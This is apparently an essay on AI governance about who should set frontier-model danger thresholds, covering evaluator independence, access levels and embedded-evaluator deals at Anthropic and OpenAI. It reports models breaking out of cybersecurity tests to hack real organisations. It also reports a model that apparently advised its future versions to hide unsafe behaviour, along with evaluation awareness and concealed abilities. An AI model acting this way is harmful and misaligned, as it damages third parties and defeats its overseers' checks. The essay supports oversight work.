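Frontier developers have largely accepted that outsiders may measure their models. CNBC (2026) reported that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws, but neither company has given an outside evaluator a vote on its thresholds. Some of the companies' harshest critics trust the evaluators little more than they trust the companies.

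### The companies' interest in where the line falls

A developer that chooses its own threshold has a reason to set it too high for its next model to reach, or to choose a test that won't reveal the danger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a broader version of this argument against Amodei's plan to slow AI development. Karpf, who studies political communication, thought Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that a commercial race made serious harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to list its shares, and Karpf thought that every part of the plan benefited the company. He expected Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

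Companies sometimes rule against themselves. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities without firm proof, although it sacrificed little because the safeguards were already running. OpenAI gave up more when it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A company's verdict on its own model therefore has some value. The conflict of interest does more damage earlier, when the company chooses a scoring rule or a growth assumption and outsiders can't tell whether it chose honestly or for its own convenience.

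Developers who choose a threshold together all share this interest. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the largest American developers "a cartel by any other name" in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026). He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to a few dominant companies writing them while asking for relief from competition law.

Gomez gave two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three credit-rating firms for use in its capital rules, but published no criteria for others to qualify. The firms earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. By Gomez's account there were still only three firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that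 cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who was qualified to sell and service them.

Adding evaluators may not solve the problem, since the rating firms in the first precedent were outside evaluators. Gomez attributes their failure to the regulator closing the market to newcomers and to the firms' dependence on the companies they graded. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could also shut out newcomers if it certified auditors without published criteria.

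Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. So does Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Their commercial motives don't make the objection wrong. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would form an anti-competitive "moat" (Baker Botts, 2026, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*).

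Ferguson's warning implies that companies may not always want a lenient line, since a large developer could benefit from a strict one that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Outsiders on a standards body would need to look for costly requirements that do little to reduce risk, as well as thresholds that are too high.

The Straits Times quoted Demis Hassabis as writing that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale computing. That is a good reason for companies to fund such a body, but it does not follow that they should control its thresholds.

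### What companies and evaluators know

The companies have a stronger claim to expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams know their systems and how they developed them in depth, so outside assessments can complement internal work but not replace it. The Forum described three jobs for outsiders, none of which is setting the threshold: confirming a developer's work, testing its conclusions by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

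An outsider who has never used an unreleased model might choose a test that its developer already knows is too easy. The developer could prevent this by sharing more information, though the Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum necessary. Much of the work of setting a threshold doesn't require knowledge of the next model. For example, whether a novice's release of a particular pathogen would be catastrophic depends on the pathogen and on public health. The Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects.

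It is useful for the people setting a threshold not to know the next model's scores, because someone who has seen those scores can put the cut-off just above them. A developer could still tell a standards panel which tests had stopped distinguishing between models without revealing how its unreleased model had scored.

Evaluators who work with several developers have knowledge that no single developer has. METR, for instance, could compare GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of cheating with that of other models. Such evaluators can also notice that a test is easier for one company's model because of the software around it, or that two companies describe the same result differently. The Forum acknowledged that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. An evaluator that has used one method on several companies' models is therefore especially valuable in drafting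 a shared threshold.

### The incidents during Irregular's tests

In 2026, Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models before release, worked with four of the largest developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. During its cybersecurity tests, models from all four entered the computer systems of real organisations. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its incident on an error by Irregular. These incidents are the best evidence for the objection that outside testing is itself a security risk.

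The broad cause was that the test environments had internet access even though the models had been told to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had known about the fault, and either could have done more to prevent it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the most widely reported incident to a human oversight and traces it to a single test scenario, which Irregular had since disabled.

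Anthropic found such events in only six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But evaluators run thousands of simulations for each release. If the same rate held and the runs were independent, an evaluator that ran 25,000 simulations would have about a 65% chance of at least one incident (1 − e^(−25,000/23,500) ≈ 0.65).

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the incidents at four developers suggest a problem with a supplier, because they shared one badly configured environment. Had the developers each lost control of their models separately, that would have suggested something about the models. Relying on a common evaluator for a shared threshold carries a similar risk. If every developer used the same organisation's test, an error in it could make all their models look safe at once, so a second evaluator should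 check the most important results by a different method.

The incidents are a weaker argument for keeping outsiders off a panel that sets thresholds, because nobody has to run a powerful model to vote on what counts as dangerous. Bringing all the tests back inside the companies, or handing them to governments, would not have removed the risk either. OpenAI reported that its models had also caused an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had allowed internet access to make the conditions realistic. The attack on Hugging Face came from a separate OpenAI test. Anyone who tests models with strong cyber abilities needs better containment, and Anthropic concluded that its contractors' systems require the same monitoring and protection as its own.

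Irregular notified the four developers of the incidents in late July, according to a statement in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. It timed its own public account to follow its customers' announcements, which took seven weeks. Google, the last of the four to go public, had thought disclosure unnecessary because its incidents caused the companies no harm. For much of that time, Irregular knew that four developers had the same problem and the public did not. Client confidentiality could similarly prevent an evaluator from using its most valuable knowledge on a standards panel. Developers would have to agree in advance to let it share findings with the panel, perhaps without naming the company.

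### Thresholds that reveal too much

A threshold precise enough to test against might also help an attacker. If it listed the laboratory skills that hold novices back, a novice would know what to learn first. The Forum similarly worries that detailed descriptions of safeguards could show people how to get around them.

This is a reason to publish the wording of a threshold while keeping the test questions among a small group with suitable security arrangements. Its members needn't be company employees. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, a column in India's Financial Express, proposed a similar arrangement for evaluators' reports. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold, and the public version would still give the conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. The column distinguished between protecting dangerous details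 and protecting a company from embarrassment, which a company can easily confuse if it alone decides what is too dangerous to publish.

More people would still have access to the secrets, and each extra organisation could leak them. A new testing method may help. An evaluator that tests a model through its owner's interface normally reveals its questions to the owner, while owners almost never give evaluators the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes double-blind evaluation, which aims to keep both the questions and the model confidential. Researchers led by Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. If it also worked for the most capable models, evaluators could give several developers' models the same secret test without any of the developers seeing it.

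### Whether more parties would make revision too slow

Companies can change their own thresholds quickly, as Anthropic did twice in 2026. By comparison, the EU's Code of Practice took about eight months to go from first draft to final version. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would have quadrupled in that time. TechRadar reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for letting companies set the pace, saying they should run as fast as they can and pause if a product isn't going to be safe.

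A panel could avoid most of this delay by revising some parts of a threshold faster than others. Society's view of how many deaths count as a catastrophe changes slowly, so the panel could revise the harm scenario and the acceptable level of risk slowly and in public. A smaller technical group could replace an outdated test in weeks. Slow revision also has an advantage, because it would make it harder for a company to relax a threshold just after its model has crossed it.

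The panel could make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen one. For example, a few members might be able to impose a stricter cut-off for 60 days, while a looser one would need a full vote. Developers could use this power to hold back their rivals, so it would be safer to give it to members who don't sell models. This is one of the better practical reasons to give evaluators a seat on the panel.

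Fast work also has drawbacks. Irregular usually had about 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. It concluded that it needed to review its test environments more systematically before each run, though it did not blame the timetable for the incidents.

### Whether evaluators are independent enough

Karpf's main objection to embedded evaluators was that the companies would capture them. He pointed out that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are there because the government requires it, under threat of large fines. He also argued that an evaluator earning $80,000 a year would eventually apply for a similar job at Anthropic, which advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If Anthropic's backers paid the evaluators as much as its employees, the evaluators would depend on those backers instead.

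Karpf also cited the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR was too small and not independent enough to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. CNBC reported that METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, while the leading developers have thousands. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor that published an unfavourable report would stop getting business.

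METR's conduct is some evidence that evaluators can stay independent. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and it published its finding that it could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Pooled or public funding, which Anthropic favours in the long term, would also make evaluators less dependent on any one company. But honest work by one well-known organisation doesn't show that a dozen newer ones would behave the same way once their contracts were at stake.

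Capture might do more harm in setting a threshold than in measuring, because a weak threshold would apply to every developer's models. But capture might also be easier to notice in threshold-setting. If a panel published its members' votes and reasons, anyone could see whether an evaluator always sided with its largest client. A half-hearted attempt to draw out a model's best performance is much harder to spot from outside. The risk of capture is therefore at least as strong a reason for care about who runs the tests as for strict rules about who sits on the panel.

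### Who has a mandate

People who may suffer from a catastrophe have a claim to help decide how much risk is acceptable, even if they know nothing about AI. The organisations whose systems the models entered during Irregular's tests are a small example. They had no part in the tests, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. The affected organisations might well have wanted stricter rules about internet access than the developers and the evaluator had in place.

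This claim does not automatically pass to evaluators. Nobody elected METR or Apollo Research, and their staff may be more worried about AI, or more interested in it, than most of the public. Karpf observed that AI safety is a very small world. A panel of evaluators could therefore replace the companies' judgement about acceptable risk with that of another unrepresentative group. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez thought solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry.

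Evaluators have no public mandate, but neither do company boards, so this objection can't justify the present arrangement. It does mean that evaluators should address only technical questions, such as how often a test would miss a dangerous model or how long a novice would need to learn a laboratory technique, and that someone else should decide how much risk is acceptable.

### When a body certifies against its own standard

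An evaluator that helped to write a test may be reluctant to find fault with it later. Accountants call this a self-review threat. Their international code of ethics describes it, in essence, as the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or earlier work that the current job relies on. For example, an auditor who valued a company's factories and then audited its accounts would have to admit their own mistake to report that the valuation was wrong.

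Financial auditing deals with the threat partly by banning auditors from doing certain other work for the companies they audit. Karpf compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it for other services. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which generally bars a firm that audits a listed company from also keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit.

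The United States also separates the main jobs in financial reporting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation whose standards the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises, writes the rules for company accounts. Companies prepare the accounts and audit firms check them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created another body to inspect the audit firms and to take over writing audit standards from the auditors' own professional association.

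Auditors can still influence accounting standards under these rules. Audit firms comment on drafts, and former auditors have served on the standards board after cutting ties with their firms. The threat of self-review is greatest when an auditor has to judge work it did for a particular client. An evaluator could similarly comment on the wording of an industry-wide threshold with little danger of self-review, but the danger would be much greater if it designed a test for one developer and later certified that test as good enough.

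AI evaluators could easily end up judging their own work. This would happen if Anthropic hired one of the organisations that helped develop its virology tasks to confirm that those tasks could detect a CB-1 capability. The Forum recommends that assessors who repeat a developer's tests stay independent of its development process, but that might not exclude someone who had only helped design a test. Irregular plans to publish best practices for running cybersecurity evaluations safely. Its recent experience should make that advice useful, but another organisation should decide whether Irregular's own environments follow it.

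The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of the problem. Licensed verifiers would apply benchmarks they had proposed themselves, but the government would examine the tests first.

### Three ways to separate the roles

The simplest remedy is to let evaluators advise on thresholds without a vote. The panel would get most of their knowledge, and someone other than the evaluators would be responsible for the decision. Beth Barnes's possible role as a scientific adviser to the Standards Authority would fit this arrangement. But taking away the vote doesn't remove the self-review threat if the panel adopts an adviser's test and the same adviser then runs it. Developers could also ignore inconvenient advice while using the evaluators' names to reassure the public. The panel should therefore publish the advice and give its reasons for rejecting any of it.

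Alternatively, one group of evaluators could set the threshold and another could measure against it. This would directly address self-review, because the measurers would have no stake in defending the test. However, it would leave fewer evaluators to do the measuring, and they are already scarce. Suppose five organisations can test for biological risks and six developers each release four models a year. That makes 24 tests, or about five per organisation. If two organisations leave to set thresholds, the other three have to do eight each and may rush them. It would help if organisations set thresholds for a limited term, then returned to measuring but didn't judge any test they had written. People in the two groups might still be friends or former colleagues, and neither group would have a public mandate.

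The third remedy is for a public body to set the threshold while evaluators measure against it. Amodei's proposal for legislation comes close to this. Only this remedy gives the judgement about acceptable risk to people whom voters can eventually remove. It also leaves evaluators free to report that the official test is bad, because they didn't write it.

A public body has different weaknesses. The Straits Times reported that Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", and an agency under a government with that view might set a very high threshold or none. It would probably also lack the staff to write good tests alone and would depend on advice from evaluators and companies. So the first remedy would still be useful as part of the third. Evaluators could publicly propose the indicator, the scoring rule and the likely error rates, and the agency could choose the cut-off and explain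 any departure from their advice. An evaluator whose test the agency adopted would leave the official measurements to others.

Without a willing government, the companies and evaluators would have to use the second remedy for the parts most open to manipulation. For a shared test of cyber abilities, for example, one evaluator could write the rule on cheating before testing began, and another could run the test and apply the rule. The companies would still decide how much risk to accept, but they could at least publish the figure they chose and their reasons.

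## What evaluators need in order to monitor a threshold

To measure a model against a threshold, an evaluator needs the developer to provide the model, records of how it was trained, and time to test it. Developers have mostly offered a version of the model shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's practice of letting outsiders test early versions to the launch of GPT-4. Testing at that stage works well for dangers that begin when customers get the model, but less well for a threshold that a model can cross while only the company's own staff are using it.

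### Why a test just before release can miss a crossing

A model can cross a threshold for automated research before it is released, because these thresholds concern what the model does for its developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. METR attributed a large speed-up in the company's research to unreleased models of this kind. An evaluator who tested only released models would have noticed the speed-up late, perhaps after the unreleased models had helped build their successors.

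Dangerous behaviour can also start during training, and a test of the final version would come too late to catch it. Apollo Research argued this about the Hugging Face attack.

Even a well-timed test can mislead if the model recognises it. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently in each, for example more safely when tested. A model that was also capable of deception could look harmless to the evaluator and act otherwise once released. Evaluators would also need access to training records, which can contain warning signs that don't appear in the model's final answers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving advice telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

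Evaluators may not have had enough time to elicit the model's best performance. METR said it had relatively little time to test two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are now old, but short tests are no more reliable for newer ones.

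### Levels of access and the errors they prevent

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper because the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. They distinguished three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time to examine it.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, which lets evaluators inspect the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and fine-tune it (train it further).

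The information evaluators get ranges from almost nothing to details of the training data, the company's own test results and its safeguards. The time they get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues combined the first two kinds of access into three levels and matched these to three phrases in the Code. For each kind of access, the last column of the table applies their account to a danger threshold.

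| Access level | What the evaluator gets | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable | Errors it can help prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk | Missing an ability that refusals or filters hide, if the developer switches them off |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capability | Missing rare dangerous answers, or misreading a score because of chance or a flaw in the test |
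| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | "More innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Missing an ability that the model conceals or that shows only after fine-tuning |

An evaluator without pre-release access has to test the commercial product. Its safeguards may block dangerous answers the model could otherwise give, and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Even AL1 can improve on this a great deal. If the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse, with its filters turned off, the evaluator can see what someone who defeated the safeguards would get. The model's written reasoning can also help the evaluator tell whether a poor answer reflects inability or refusal.

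Grey-box access can help testers detect dangerous abilities that a model shows only rarely. Suppose a model gives a working answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries 500 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61) and might report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who tried 10,000 times would almost certainly get it. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could take a correct answer written by an expert and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. This calculation doesn't require the answer to appear during testing, but it covers only that exact wording, so it can still underestimate the danger.

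Access can also help evaluators correct results that make a model look more dangerous than it is. With information about the training data, they can check whether the model had already seen the test questions. With more time, they can try to repeat a surprising result and look for bugs in the test.

White-box access helps evaluators find abilities that a model holds back. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability that prompting did not, and examining the model's activations helps evaluators search for weaknesses more effectively than questions alone. Neither method is guaranteed to reveal a hidden ability.

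Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. People who work with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could probably manage these risks with measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, supervised rooms for reading documents, and interfaces that allow some internal tests without handing over the weights.

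Attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and run up charges on it. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believed the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but regarded both as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation with white-box access to several companies' models would be a much more attractive target than METR was then.

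It would make sense to give evaluators more access as a model's scores approach the threshold. AL1 may be enough for a model far below the threshold, since a modest error would not change the verdict. Near the threshold, missing a small amount of ability could change the verdict, so the developer would have more reason to accept the expense of AL3.

### What evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum set five minimum conditions in its letter on embedded evaluators. It published the letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit such evaluators to Anthropic.

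1. Evaluators are independent of the companies, control what they write, and disclose and limit their conflicts of interest.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only a few interests, such as security and intellectual property.
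4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding continues when they make them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, except where this would expose data belonging to customers or other third parties.

The line to the board could give evaluators some influence over thresholds, though the letter doesn't ask for a vote on them. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees safety decisions, so an evaluator who thought a threshold was too high could tell the people able to change it before the next model reached it.

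The Forum cited the AEF-1 standard as an example of turning such conditions into fixed terms. Charnock and colleagues described AEF-1 as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. The access required therefore depends on the question. An evaluator checking whether a model can plan a virus synthesis may need a version without safeguards, while one checking whether it deceives its developers may need training records. A common standard should also save evaluators and companies from negotiating every agreement from scratch. According to the Forum, Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. But Charnock and colleagues objected that AEF-1, like the EU Code, does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a company and an evaluator could still disagree about what is sufficient.

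### What Anthropic agreed with its evaluators

The companies were slower to settle what evaluators could publish. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though a person familiar with Anthropic's talks said the company had since become more open. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* included this account and the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October.

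Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model designs are off limits. Anthropic worries that the designs could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share designs, after an internal check, when there is a strong enough reason. NDTV gave no end date for the placement.

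METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's consent. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

Anthropic gives METR more rights than its other evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-level access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

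SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it currently needs Anthropic's permission to publish, even though it is the specialist best placed to judge whether a model has reached CB-1 or the threshold for novel weapons. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review.

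Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but was still working out the details when it announced the partnership in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. By mid-October the work was still at an early stage, and Faculty had more limited access and publication rights than METR had.

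Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. But one of its precautions may limit what METR can contribute to a shared threshold. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. METR is also assessing OpenAI, and a comparison of what its staff learn inside the two companies would presumably have to rely on what both allow it to publish.

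### What OpenAI agreed, and whether it kept its promise

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four evaluators can receive source code, training data, test data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs.

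METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour unintended by the developers, in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities, but it is limited to that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

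Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to Apollo's announcement (described in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers, for agreed models and periods |
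| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model design | Information it considers technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | No company veto over findings | Independent conclusions, but findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
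| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact information just because it was unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that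 Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to back away quietly from the promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thought the programme might well satisfy the Accord but clearly did not meet Altman's pledge.

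The critics are right about the pledge. An employee doesn't need clearance to talk to each colleague, and few employees' access ends after four months. OpenAI can be excused for experimenting because there is no common standard, but that doesn't explain why these terms are narrower than the ones Anthropic had announced a month earlier. Still, an assessor who can examine training data and unfinished models can find problems that no test just before release would catch. For a specific technical question, that access may be more useful than casual Slack messages, which would be better for learning how the company reached a decision, such as whether somebody had proposed a stricter cut-off and lost the argument.

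### Can an embedded evaluator declare a crossing?

METR has already disputed Anthropic's account of how close the company was to its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

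The dispute was about whether AI had made Anthropic's research twice as fast. In its public August report, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company considered this more likely to be too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

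The public report was accurate as far as it went, but only the private figures showed how close the company came to the opposite verdict. METR's broader study of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks, estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had set its threshold at exactly two on this measure, the best estimate would have been below the threshold, but most of the interval would have been above it. METR could supply these figures, but someone still had to decide how certain evaluators must be before they count a threshold as crossed.

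According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read the broader study, went further and said that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her comment also covered newer models than the review of the August report did, so the two judgements don't necessarily conflict.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions made the evidence hard for others to check. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of what it had seen was open to several interpretations.

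Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. This is a good reason to hide the techniques behind the speed-up, but a weaker one for hiding how a company compared its model with a threshold, because readers need only the score, the scoring rule and the cut-off to follow that comparison.

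McCandlish also said that this study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The study still shows what the embedded team could probably do with similar publication rights. METR could publish its view that a model had crossed a threshold and argue for a different threshold, and Anthropic could not veto either. But the terms Anthropic announced do not require it to accept METR's view or act on it.

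OpenAI's first assessments are less directly related to its danger thresholds because they focus on alignment and safeguards. None of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold in biology or cybersecurity. An assessor examining an unreleased model might find evidence that it has crossed a threshold, but Apollo's access covers only the claims agreed for its assessment. Neither company has announced a formal way for an embedded evaluator to propose changing a threshold.

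### Apollo's method of testing claims

Apollo starts with a claim the developer wants others to believe, then asks for evidence that could support or disprove it. At OpenAI, it will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

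The four claims partly make up for one another's weaknesses. For instance, a model that recognises tests might pass all of them, but records of training and internal use could still show a problem. Apollo will report on training first and on the remaining claims later.

Apollo Research points out that a developer cannot publish all the sensitive material behind a claim about its unfinished models, so outsiders have little reason to trust the claim. An independent organisation can review the material and publish only its conclusion.

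For a danger threshold, the claim might be that no version of a model, at any point in training, scored above the cut-off with its safeguards removed. An evaluator could check the saved versions and publish a yes or no without revealing any test questions. But the method requires a claim precise enough to check, and CB-1 does not provide one because it has no cut-off.

Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) described claims that companies can keep control of their AI systems as too vague to verify or disprove, and argued that no company had made a set of them covering all the important questions. She wanted outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming their own hypotheses about a risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

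Cotra gave three reasons for publishing evaluation methods in detail. First, competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn from what others publish, and current reports rarely give enough detail to copy a method. Second, publication brings in scientists who would suffer from a disaster but have less to gain from fast development. Third, it lets other experts judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

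Cotra's approach seems better for writing a threshold, when developers still have to agree on what to measure and be able to repeat one another's tests. Apollo's would work well afterwards, once the threshold is precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. But publishing the evidence is difficult. Cotra acknowledged that METR had withheld the prompts and code behind its report on the Hugging Face attack. Six weeks after her essay, METR had to publish its study of Anthropic without most of its best evidence.

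### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the results of a pilot that came closer to a shared measurement than most outside work. METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same period and asked whether AI agents inside each company could start and sustain a rogue deployment, in which the agents operate without the company's permission.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each company also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report.

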